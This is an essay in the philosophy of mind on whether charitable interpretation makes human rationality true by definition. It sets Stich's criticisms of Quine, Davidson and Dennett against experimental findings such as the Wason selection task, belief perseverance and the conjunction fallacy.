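# Does charitable interpretation make human rationality true by definition?

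## Charity in interpretation and the charge against it

The principle of charity is a rule for working out what other people think and mean. An interpreter who follows it assumes that a person's beliefs are mostly true, mostly consistent and reasonably formed, and doubts any interpretation that makes the person look foolish. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Neil L. Wilson coined the phrase in 1959. Over the next fifteen years, the American philosophers W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett each made some version of the rule central to an account of language or mind. Some of these accounts imply that a creature has beliefs at all only if it is largely rational. Stephen Stich, another American philosopher, spent much of the 1980s objecting to that implication. He worried that it settles by definition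 how well people reason, which psychologists ought to find out by experiment.

### Many interpretations fit the same behaviour

An example from Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) shows why an interpreter needs some such rule. Two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The speaker may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" for what everyone else calls a ketch and have made no mistake about the boat. Davidson stops there, but people also speak for reasons, so considering their desires adds at least one more possibility. The speaker may know the boat is a ketch and want to tease a friend who is vain about boats.

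| What "yawl" means to the speaker | What the speaker believes | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|
| yawl | the boat is a yawl (false) | to share the sight |
| ketch | the boat is a ketch (true) | to share the sight |
| yawl | the boat is a ketch (true) | to tease |

Every row predicts the same sentence. An interpreter who knew what the word meant and that the speaker was sincere could infer the belief, and one who knew the belief could infer the meaning. At the outset the interpreter knows neither. The interpreter can observe only that the speaker holds the sentence true, which Davidson calls "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief.

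Further observation is of limited help. If the speaker calls every ketch a yawl for a year, teasing becomes an implausible explanation, but the speaker could still have a lasting false belief or be using the word in an unusual way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of someone who keeps calling emeralds "blue". The interpreter can say that this person means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or means blue and is wrong about them. Either reading works if the interpreter applies it consistently and adjusts everything else to match.

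Philosophers call this indeterminacy: rival interpretations remain even when all the behavioural evidence is in. Beliefs and desires trade off against each other in the same way. An honest aim with a false belief can lead to the same act as a mischievous aim with a true one. Philosophers disagree about how much indeterminacy an interpreter must accept. David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. If two interpretations met all of Lewis's constraints but gave Karl radically different beliefs and desires, Lewis would have concluded that a constraint was missing. Dennett, by contrast, thinks two interpretations can tie for best, with no further fact making one of them correct.

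### Quine, Davidson and Dennett

Quine considers radical translation, in which a linguist meets speakers of a wholly unknown language and has only their assents and dissents as evidence. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing at other rabbits and at an owl. But "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" passes all the same tests.

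Charity rules out translations that have the speakers saying absurd things, but it does not break that tie. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, quotes the maxim from Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) that assertions "startlingly false on the face of them" are likely to come from "hidden differences of language". Quine's reason is that a speaker's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation".

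Quine had a tighter argument about logic. The linguist identifies the native word for "not" as the one that turns a short sentence people assent to into one they dissent from, and vice versa. The word for "and" is the one that joins two short sentences into a compound that people assent to exactly when they assent to both parts. Suppose a traveller reports a tribe that assents to some sentence of the form "p and not p". Its members must then assent to both p and "not p", by the test for "and". But anyone who assents to "not p" dissents from p, by the test for "not". So they both assent to p and dissent from it, which is absurd, and Quine concludes that the traveller has mistranslated.

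No one had to visit the tribe to reach that conclusion. This is a very small example of what Stich complained about, and its scope is limited. As Gibson points out, the tests don't rule out someone who accepts "all P are not P", so Quine has to rely on the looser maxim to exclude that case.

Davidson's version, radical interpretation, gives the interpreter the bigger job of building a theory that states the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. The evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. Suppose a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. To infer that "'Es regnet' is true if and only if it is raining", the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is generally right about the weather. Davidson turns this assumption into a policy. As far as possible, the interpreter assigns each sentence truth conditions that, in the interpreter's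 own opinion, obtain when the speaker holds it true, while leaving room for simplicity and for errors that can be explained. Davidson writes that if we want to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters". In the boat example, this policy favours reading the speaker as using "yawl" in an unusual way, provided the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view.

Dennett cared about prediction more than translation. The intentional stance, which he introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971), is one of three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance one works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance one assumes that it will do what its design calls for, as when one looks at an alarm clock and predicts when it will ring. When a system is too complicated for either, a chess computer for instance, one can ask what a sensible player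 would do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the steps:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The fundamental rule for belief is to "attribute those beliefs the system ought to have", and a matching rule covers desire. The predictor starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational, so that they believe everything their beliefs imply and never contradict themselves, and then weakens this assumption as needed. The predictor can attribute false beliefs, but these need a special explanation of how they arose. A man wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one and that he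 is sitting a yard from the barstool.

### Truth, coherence and the status of the rule

The word "charity" covers two distinct demands on an interpreter. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, uses Davidson's later names for them. Under the Principle of Correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely true, especially those that respond to the speaker's surroundings. Under the Principle of Coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's attitudes fit together and that the speaker's actions make sense given those attitudes. A speaker can have coherent attitudes without true beliefs, like the victim of Descartes's evil demon, who reasons perfectly about a world that doesn't exist. A speaker can also see accurately what is in front of them and draw terrible conclusions from it.

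Coherence is the demand that matters for a question about rationality, and Ludwig thinks it is better supported than the assumption of true beliefs. Davidson's argument for that assumption requires that any possible speaker could interpret any other, in any circumstances, from public evidence alone. Ludwig doubts that the nature of language guarantees this. Actual interpreters can rely on having the same kind of body and mind as the people they meet.

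Readers of Quine have disagreed about what sort of rule charity is, and Gibson sorts their answers. Christopher Hookway takes Quine's charity to be a convenience, a way of picking the most useful of several acceptable translations. Hans-Johann Glock takes it to be a heuristic, based on charitable interpretations being more likely to be right. A third reading makes it constitutive, so that being interpretable as largely rational is part of what it is to have beliefs. Quine's phrase "less likely" suggests the heuristic, since something unlikely can still be true, but Gibson tentatively favours the constitutive reading. Davidson leaves less room for disagreement, calling charity "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". Dennett holds that to be a believer just is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.

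Suppose an interpreter presumes that a speaker is consistent, then hears the speaker defend a plain contradiction for half an hour. If charity is a working rule, the interpreter can drop the presumption and report that the speaker is inconsistent. If charity is constitutive, the interpreter must conclude either that they have misidentified the speaker's beliefs or that the speaker has no beliefs to identify. So only constitutive charity could make it true by definition that people are rational.

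Stich (1985) points out in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that, on Dennett's view, people must be rational only if one can usefully view them as having beliefs. But hardly anyone doubts that people have beliefs, so the view still leads almost directly to the conclusion that people are rational.

### The charge

If every ascription of an irrational belief or inference counts as a misinterpretation, no experiment could show that people reason badly. A psychologist might give some students a logic problem, find that most get it wrong, and report that they reason badly. Under this rule, the report cannot be correct. Either the students understood the problem in a way the psychologist did not intend, or they wanted something other than the right answer, or they had no beliefs on the matter and so drew no inference, good or bad. The same replies are available whatever the experiment and its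 result, so a seemingly empirical question is settled in advance. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011) predicts that under such a rule the scientific study of human reasoning would "wither and die".

Stich also objected that the rule misdescribes how people interpret each other. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change. A strict follower of charity has to explain the mistake by the boy's beliefs (he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents) or his desires (he wants to cheat). Stich says he would first assume that the boy isn't yet good at doing sums in his head. In the table above, the strict interpreter may change the entry for meaning, belief or desire, but may not add a column for how well the person reasons.

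Dennett wrote in 1978 that when a person avows contradictory beliefs, "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". Stich replied that this is a tautology if an intentional description is a description of an ideally rational system, but false if it is the kind of thing people ordinarily say about a man who has miscalculated the balance in his checking account.

The force of this charge depends on how much rationality the interpreter has to assume. If the interpreter must assume perfect rationality, the charge looks exactly right. But Dennett also wrote of revising that assumption downward, and Stich complains that Dennett moves between a hard line and a soft one, often within a single paper. Quine, on Stich's own reading, ruled out only *obvious* inconsistency, and Davidson allowed for errors that can be explained.

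Ludwig defends a form of constitutive charity that requires only *largely* rational patterns. He argues that an experimenter can recognise a wrong answer as a mistake only by already seeing the subject as someone who understood the instructions and responded more or less sensibly. If so, psychologists can discover any number of particular failings, but not a population of believers who are irrational through and through. This version settles much less by definition, but it is also vaguer, since Ludwig grants that no precise cut-off exists. Dennett does offer a figure, guessing that fewer than ten percent of a person's beliefs fall outside his rule for attributing relevant truths, but it has little bearing on how well anyone reasons from one belief to the next.

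### Stich's papers and the book of 1990

In a review of Stich's *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Bermúdez calls Stich a central figure in the philosophy of mind and of psychology since the 1970s. Stich's best-known book before the one at issue here was *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief* (1983), so he came to this debate already a critic of the everyday notion of belief.

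Stich developed his argument about rationality in papers published during the 1980s. Two of them, from 1980 and 1981, deal with Dennett. Also in 1980, he and the psychologist Richard Nisbett attacked the idea that an inference is justified if it survives reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of a person's rules of inference and particular judgements. In 1985 Stich widened his target to three arguments that experiments could not demonstrate irrationality, two of them Dennett's, and said his sympathies were "squarely with the psychologists". In 1988 he considered cognitive diversity, the possibility that people differ substantially in how they form and revise beliefs, and asked how anyone could then tell which people reason well.

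Stich (1990), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, combined these points into one argument. He begins by defending the psychologists' unflattering picture of everyday reasoning against writers who think widespread irrationality is impossible on conceptual or biological grounds. The biological argument is that natural selection favours true beliefs and therefore rational ways of forming them. Stich had already replied in the 1981 paper that an animal that falls ill once from a food and then avoids everything like it may have mostly false beliefs about what is poisonous and still do very well.

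Having argued that irrationality is possible, Stich asks in the book what separates good reasoning from bad. Stich (1991), a précis of two chapters, describes the two widely accepted answers that those chapters attack. One appeals to the analysis of ordinary notions such as justification, and the other to truth. Stich proposes instead that reasoning is a tool, to be judged pragmatically by what it does for the people who use it, and he accepts the relativism that comes with this. The argument about charity has to come first, because if charity guaranteed that all believers reason in much the same good way, there would be little to compare.

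Reviewers disagreed with nearly all of Stich's book. In *The Fragility of Reason*, Dretske read Stich as trying to undermine the whole analytic tradition in epistemology. He thought Stich had failed but had raised "deep and troubling issues." *The anastylosis of reason* (1992) agreed with the chapter on evolution and disagreed with the other five, including the one on charity.

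## Experiments in which people seem to reason badly

Stich opens his 1985 paper with three findings from experimental psychology, and his case against charity depends on at least some of them showing real errors in reasoning. A charitable interpreter will first suppose that the subjects misread the question, relied on an unstated assumption or wanted something other than the right answer. But these are guesses about what the subjects thought or wanted, and psychologists have found ways to check many of them.

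### The selection task

Peter Wason, a British psychologist, reported the first experiments with the selection task in 1966. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The subject has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

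The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. The A could have an odd number on its back, and the 7 could have a vowel. The rule doesn't cover consonants, so the K doesn't matter. The 4 can't break the rule whether its back has a vowel or a consonant, though people are tempted to choose it.

Few people solve Wason's selection task. Stich cites a group of 128 university students in which only five did. *Psychology Classics* (2012) reports that typically about 45% of people pick the A and the 4, 35% pick the A alone, and 4% pick the correct pair. Forty years after Wason's first experiments, Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) put the usual success rate on abstract versions below 10%.

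Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird also studied what people do when they learn that they have gone wrong. In one version, a mask covers half of each card, and the rule is that any card with a circle on its left half also has one on its right half. Suppose a student asks to see only the card with a circle on the left. The experimenter uncovers that card and also the card with no circle on the right. There is a circle under each mask, so the second card breaks the rule. Many students agreed that it did, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first card. The magazine Nautilus quotes another subject, who felt "very unhappy" about the original choice but added, "I would still choose the same ones".

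People do much better with some other rules of the same form. When the cards were envelopes and the rule was "If it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (five old pence), 22 of 24 subjects correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one without a 5d stamp. This effect may not be dependable, as Richard Griggs and James Cox called it "elusive" in the title of work cited in a footnote to Stich's paper. But Griggs and Cox later found a version that most people solve. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, gives the rule as anyone drinking beer must be over 20, and says most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the person who is too young. Many more variations followed, and Stich, in *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, called the results "a bewildering pattern", with no obvious feature separating the easy versions from the hard ones.

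People's success with the beer rule gives the charitable interpreter some support, because it shows that they know how to look for a counterexample. But the two tasks are not quite the same, since the bar inspector takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, while Wason's subjects have to find out whether the rule is true.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offered a more ambitious defence of the usual answers in 1994. On their account, people treat the cards as samples from a larger world and look for the ones from which they are likely to learn most about whether the rule holds there. An everyday case shows why this could favour the "wrong" card. Suppose that one diner in ten at a restaurant ate oysters and one in five fell ill. An investigator wants to know whether everyone who ate the oysters fell ill or whether the oysters had nothing to do with it, and at first thinks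 the two equally likely. The investigator can ask an oyster eater about their health, ask an ill diner what they ate, and so on.

Information theory gives a way to score each question by its expected information gain, which is the investigator's uncertainty before asking minus their average uncertainty after hearing the answer. If the investigator gives the oyster theory probability *p*, their uncertainty in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 at even odds and 0 when they are certain.

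| Diner questioned | Matching card | What the investigator might learn | Chance of this if oysters always cause illness | Chance if oysters are irrelevant | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate oysters | A | fell ill | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| Fell ill | 4 | ate oysters | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Stayed well | 7 | ate oysters | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| Ate something else | K | fell ill | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

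A healthy diner has only a 5% chance of reporting oysters, which would refute the theory. The other 95% of the time, the answer would raise the theory's probability only slightly, from 50% to about 53%. An ill diner can't refute the theory, but has a 30% chance of reporting oysters, which would raise its probability to 83%. The ranking is therefore A, 4, 7, K, and the two most common answers to Wason's problem are the A alone and the A with the 4.

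Logic alone can't refute this defence, because the dispute is over which question the subjects were trying to answer. But the ranking depends on oysters and illness both being uncommon, whereas about a fifth of letters are vowels and half of numbers are even. With those figures, the 7 is worth about 0.11 bits and the 4 only 0.03, so an ideal investigator who attended to the actual cards would choose the 7 over the 4. Oaksford and Chater answer that people assume rarity by default, since most things mentioned in everyday rules are rare.

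Information gain seems better at explaining why people choose the 4 than at showing that they are right to choose it. If the subjects understood the instructions, the choice is still a mistake. The version Stich quotes asks whether the rule is true "for these cards", and which cards one must see to settle the question "decisively". Stich says these subjects clearly understood the problem. He can't show this for all of them, but some students watched a card break the rule and still denied that they had needed to see it. Their denial is hard to explain by supposing that they were testing whether the rule holds beyond these cards.

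### Belief perseverance

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, one with 60 female high school students and one with 144 female undergraduates. In the task that Stich describes, subjects tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones while the experimenter gave them false feedback on their performance. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, subjects were told that they had got 10, 17 or 24 right out of 25.

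The experimenter then admitted the deception and showed each subject the instruction sheet that had assigned her to the failure, average or success group. Later, supposedly for a different purpose, the subjects estimated how well they had really done and how well they would do at similar tasks.

A subject who knows that the feedback was fake should give it no weight. She might have other reasons to think well or badly of her judgement, but the feedback was assigned at random, so the three groups should have given about the same estimates on average. Instead, the success group still rated themselves well above the average group, and the failure group rated themselves below it.

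The experimenter had just admitted to lying, so perhaps the subjects had reason to doubt the confession. Or perhaps a subject in the success group, while she still believed the feedback, thought of real reasons why she might be good at the task, such as always being quick to notice when a friend is unhappy, and kept those reasons afterwards. This second explanation is psychologically plausible, but it would still mean she made an error. If she had been told she was failing, she would have looked for reasons why she was bad at the task. The false feedback determined which memories she consulted, so she should have given them less weight.

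The failure group held on to an unflattering belief, so the subjects were not just protecting their self-esteem. In the second experiment, observers who watched a subject's session and overheard the debriefing also kept their false impressions of that subject.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard also tried a fuller debriefing, in which the experimenter explained how impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This generally removed the subjects' false beliefs about themselves. If the subjects had distrusted the experimenter, further explanation from the same person probably wouldn't have worked so well. So the error persists after an ordinary debriefing, at least in these fairly small, all-female samples, but people can correct it once they know how it arises.

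### The conjunction fallacy

In Stich's remaining example, subjects read a personality profile and judge how likely the person is to belong to various groups. If they think a man is rather unlikely to be a lawyer and rather likely to be a Republican, they judge him moderately likely to be a Republican lawyer. They therefore rate him more likely to be a Republican lawyer than to be a lawyer. This can't be right, because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. In general, the probability of A and B together can't exceed the probability of B alone.

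Stich seems to have adapted the example for American readers. In *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) describe an experiment of this kind that they ran in Jerusalem in 1974 with 184 subjects. They combined a category that fitted a profile with one that clashed with it, as in a cab driver who belongs to the Labor party. Some subjects ranked a list containing the two categories separately, and others ranked a list containing the combination. The combination ranked higher than its less fitting half. But no subject ranked both, so no one contradicted themselves.

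*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Subjects ranked a single list of eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the second statement above the first, as did 85% of a group of Stanford doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability.

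Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge probability by resemblance, using a shortcut called the representativeness heuristic. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, so people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller.

Critics have suggested that the subjects were following the ordinary rules of conversation. Speakers normally say as much as is useful, so when "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and active feminist", a sensible reader may take the shorter statement to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Suppose that of 100 women like Linda, five are bank tellers and four of those five are feminists. A subject who read the shorter statement this way could rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable without breaking any law of probability, since it describes four of the women and "non-feminist bank teller" describes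 only one.

Critics can also point out that "probable" in ordinary speech can mean something like "plausible" or "a good guess". The word "and" is ambiguous too. A discount for students and pensioners is open to anyone who is either, and if "bank tellers and feminists" is read the same way, it describes a bigger group than "bank tellers".

Tversky and Kahneman anticipated much of this and ran what they call "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule. Some of their results are below, along with others from the same paper.

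| Task | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Say which of the two statements about Linda is more probable | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for an imagined $10 | 56% |
| Bet on sequences of die rolls, for a real $25 | 65% |
| Estimate the percentage of men who have had heart attacks, and who are over 55 and have had heart attacks | 65% |
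| The same, but estimate how many men out of 100 | 25% |
| The same, after also estimating how many of the 100 are over 55 | 11% |

The "whether or not" wording explicitly rules out reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", yet most subjects still made the error. The error rate fell from 82% to 57%, which suggests that misreading may account for some of the original answers. But the new wording also mentions feminism, which makes the statement sound more like Linda.

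The die bets are harder to reinterpret. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and the experimenter rolls it 20 times. The subject picks a sequence and wins if it turns up on successive rolls. One option is red, green, red, red, red, and another is the same sequence with an extra green at the front. Anyone who wins with the longer sequence would also have won with the shorter one, which is therefore the better bet. But the longer one has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more like what this die would produce. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. The problem contains neither "and" nor "probable", and the students presumably wanted to win.

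Most of the students had probably not noticed that one sequence contained the other. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students an argument that pointed this out and an argument from resemblance, 76% endorsed the correct one. But when 58 students had a similar choice about Linda, 65% preferred the argument from resemblance.

Researchers have also asked people directly what they had understood. In one study, doctors judged a combination of a typical and a rare symptom more probable than the rare symptom alone. When asked, 60 of 62 doctors said they had taken the rare symptom to be one symptom among others. This counts against the charitable interpretation that they took it to be the patient's *only* symptom.

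In the heart attack questions, asking for a count out of 100 men instead of a percentage cut the error rate from 65% to 25%. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues think that counting removes the ambiguity of "probability", so fewer people had committed the fallacy than the original results suggested.

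Hertwig and Kahneman tested their disagreement together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and got mixed results. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the main design with 1,032 people. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig had expected the clumsier wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the effect, because it can't be read as "either bank tellers or feminists", but the average was practically the same, at 19.6.

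So counting alone does not remove the stereotype's influence. It seems to help most when one person answers both questions and can compare them, as in the heart attack study. In the replication, each participant answered about only one group, so they could not compare the two and, as in Jerusalem, nobody contradicted themselves.

The same replication included a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, but the effect did not appear for him. The average was 18.4 for "Republicans" and 15.2 for "Republicans and artists". Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James resembled an artist less than Linda resembled a feminist. That fits the resemblance theory, but they offered it after seeing the result. The fallacy is real and easy to produce with a profile like Linda's. It is much less clear how often people commit it outside such examples, and Tversky and Kahneman say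 they designed their problems to elicit it.

Tversky and Kahneman say that psychologists should apply "interpretive charity", and they applied it to their own work. In an early study, subjects thought that an athletic man with little interest in intellectual matters was more likely to be a gym teacher than a teacher. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that "teacher" could naturally be read as excluding gym teachers, and stopped relying on the example. They count an answer as a fallacy when most of the people who gave it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error and not just misread the words.

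Many of the Linda answers meet that test. Tversky and Kahneman interviewed 36 graduate students who had taken part. More than two-thirds agreed on reflection that their answer had been wrong, and only one claimed to have misinterpreted the question. The interviewers had put the correct argument to them, which may have pushed some into agreeing. Still, a strict interpreter who charitably insists that these students' first answers were right must say that they were mistaken when they later called those answers wrong.

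## The argument that only rational creatures have beliefs

According to the conceptual argument, widespread irrationality is impossible because having beliefs at all requires being rational. A psychologist who reports that most of a class reasoned badly about four cards assumes that the students had beliefs about the cards and drew conclusions from them, and the argument challenges that assumption. Stich reconstructs the argument from Dennett's writings, though he says only that Dennett has "at least flirted" with it.

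Dennett calls something an intentional system if one can usefully predict its behaviour from the intentional stance. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To say that a creature has beliefs and desires is to treat it as an intentional system.
2. An intentional system is rational. It believes what it ought to believe, given its senses, needs and history, and it acts as those beliefs and its desires make it rational to act.
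3. So only rational creatures have beliefs.
4. Inferring is a way of producing new beliefs, from old ones or from perception.
5. So any creature that infers at all infers rationally.

Suppose a student infers irrationally. By step 2 she isn't an intentional system, so by step 1 she has no beliefs. But inference produces beliefs, so she can't have inferred anything, which contradicts the supposition.

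None of this implies that people must be rational, since they could have turned out to have no beliefs. Someone could accept the first two steps and the experimental results, and conclude that people have no beliefs. Dennett has a strong reason to avoid that conclusion. As Stich explains, Dennett thinks human dignity and responsibility depend on people having beliefs and desires, and he wants the claim that people have these to be safe from almost anything scientists might discover about the brain.

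The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 5. If step 2 requires only that a creature be rational on the whole, the creature could still make any particular inference badly, just as a generally truthful person can tell a lie. The argument rules out an experimental finding only if "rational" covers the inferences that the psychologist tested.

### Why contradictory beliefs are hard to ascribe

Dennett supports step 2 with an observation he credits to Quine, that an obvious contradiction is the best sign an interpreter can have of getting someone's beliefs wrong. Suppose Ann sets off for the bakery. Her walk is evidence that she believes it is open, and therefore that she doesn't believe it is shut. Dennett thinks that whatever supports one of two contradictory ascriptions counts against the other. So no behaviour supports ascribing both beliefs to Ann. Ascribing both doesn't predict anything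 either, since she would go out for bread if she believed the bakery was open and stay at home if she believed it was shut.

Ann might *say* both that the bakery is open and that it is shut. Dennett thinks the interpreter then has two options, and that neither is stable. The interpreter can tell Ann that she can't mean what she says, which overrides her authority about her own mind. Or the interpreter can take her at her word and credit her with an irrational set of beliefs, from which nobody can predict what she will do.

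This reasoning is persuasive when both beliefs bear on the same act at the same moment. But on Sunday evening Ann might plan to buy bread at the bakery the next day and also mention to a neighbour that it never opens on Mondays. We would naturally say that she believes the bakery will be open tomorrow, believes it is shut on Mondays, and hasn't put the two together. From this description we can predict that she will set out in the morning, and that she will groan if someone asks her what day it is. Her plan is evidence that she has the first belief and her remark is evidence that she has the second, so neither cancels the other.

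Stich grants that a blatant contradiction suggests a misinterpretation, and that step 2 would explain why. But the much weaker assumption that people seldom make blatant mistakes would explain it too. Suppose a linguist's dictionary makes one sensible remark in 20 look contradictory, while only one remark in 1,000 is a flat contradiction that the speaker really believes. A contradiction in translation is then about 50 times as likely to come from the dictionary as from the speaker. Now suppose two remarks conflict in a way that only a four-step proof would reveal. If a third of speakers would miss such a conflict, and the dictionary produces false ones as often as before, the conflict is more than six times as likely to come from the speaker as from the dictionary. So the weaker assumption explains why interpreters distrust obvious contradictions but readily accept subtle ones, whereas step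 2, read strictly, implies that they should distrust both.

A defender of constitutive charity can ask how the linguist knows that flat contradictions are so rare. The linguist could only learn this by interpreting people, and had to presume that they were mostly consistent to begin interpreting them. It seems to me that no estimate of how often people contradict themselves can come before all interpretation, so the interpreter does need a presumption to start from. But it doesn't follow that the interpreter can never revise it. An astronomer may calibrate a new telescope on stars whose positions she trusts, and later use it to correct some of those positions.

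### Perfect rationality, a fixed bridgehead or something less

In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich separates three requirements that step 2 might impose.

| Requirement | What every believer must do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | believe everything that follows from its beliefs, and never contradict itself | any error of reasoning |
| Fixed bridgehead | make certain specified inferences, whatever else it gets wrong | errors in those inferences |
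| Minimal rationality | make some of the inferences its beliefs call for, but no inference in particular | reasoning that is bad throughout |

Minimal rationality requires only that each believer make some inference, whereas a fixed bridgehead requires at least one inference that all believers make. The first doesn't imply the second, just as everyone has a mother but no one is everyone's mother.

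Perfect rationality is too much to require of anyone who has beliefs. A perfectly rational person who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win, because the rules determine the answer. Stich describes an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin by setting the controls wrongly. Perhaps the computer was down and he made a slip when he worked out the setting by hand, or perhaps he could see an asteroid through the window and forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, and both credit him with beliefs while denying that he drew the right conclusion from them. Desires can be irrational too. In another of Stich's examples, Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he still wants the bar at the checkout, buys it and eats it.

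Dennett could lower the standard, but at one point he resisted doing so. He wrote that fixing a permissible level of error for believers would be like adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves is legal. I doubt that this clever comparison helps him.

Two beginners who overlook an illegal move on the thirtieth turn have still played chess, though badly, and this is clear without an exact limit on how many illegal moves a game of chess can contain. The rules forbid such moves without exception, but they don't imply that a single one turns the game into something else. Similarly, logic can forbid every contradiction without implying that a person who believes one has no beliefs.

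Dennett also defends his view by saying that he never meant to describe the everyday notion of belief exactly as it stands. He compares his project to Church's thesis, the proposal that replaced mathematicians' loose idea of a step-by-step procedure with an exact one. His replacement for belief is supposed to keep only "the parts of folk psychology worth caring about". If so, examples of what people ordinarily say can't refute him by themselves.

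Stich responds with two examples of factory workers to show that the replacement would lose something worth keeping. Oscar is a safety engineer who fails to halt a dangerous operation, which ends in an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but nobody could have known of the entailment until a Cambridge professor proved a new theorem six months later. Otto has the simpler job of ordering an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes, and he does nothing. He says that he had memorised the plan, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to give the order.

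Oscar has an excellent excuse. A perfectly rational believer in his place would have believed the equation, so on the strict notion of belief, either Oscar believed it too or he had no beliefs at all. Neither conclusion would be of use to a board of inquiry. Otto has no excuse, and his story is so hard to believe that the board would start looking for a hidden motive. Dennett's observation about blatant irrationality holds for Otto but not for Oscar.

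A more modest requirement is a fixed "bridgehead" of shared beliefs and inferences. The British philosopher Martin Hollis argued in the 1960s that an anthropologist can't begin to understand an unknown language without sharing one with its speakers. A natural candidate is the inference from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". If people never made inferences of this form, an interpreter would have no reason to translate any of their words as "and". But someone without the concept of "and" could still believe that it is wet. So the inference may be necessary for having some beliefs, such as the belief that it is cold and wet, but not for having beliefs at all.

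The claim that no one can believe a contradiction is no more plausible. The logician Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are true, including the one that arises from the sentence "This sentence is false". His opponents argue against this belief at length, which would be odd if he couldn't hold it. They might say that he means something unusual by "not", but he would disagree, and he knows the alternatives better than almost anyone.

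So a person can apparently fail to make any single one of these inferences and still have beliefs, but it doesn't follow that a person could fail to make all of them and still have beliefs. A reader can recognise a long word with any one letter misprinted, but not with all of them misprinted. Stich accepts this and concedes that believers must be minimally rational, a condition that Cherniak (1981) had already worked out in *Minimal Rationality*. Levin (1988), in *Must Reasons be Rational?*, requires even less, and denies that a creature with beliefs and desires must act on principles that generally get things right.

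If "rationality" in step 2 means minimal rationality, the conceptual argument shows only that any creature that infers must make some good inferences. The students who chose the wrong cards meet that condition easily, since they could read the instructions and work out what the experimenter wanted them to do.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

In Stich's example, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer pays with a quarter, and the boy gives back a dime and a penny, which is 11 cents instead of 13. This looks like a simple counterexample to step 2, but Dennett thought it supported his view.

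The customer can check the explanations that would make the boy rational. If he thought a quarter was worth 23 cents, he would refuse to give five nickels for one. If he thought the price was 14 cents, he would say so when asked. If he passes such tests and seems honest, bad arithmetic is the obvious remaining explanation.

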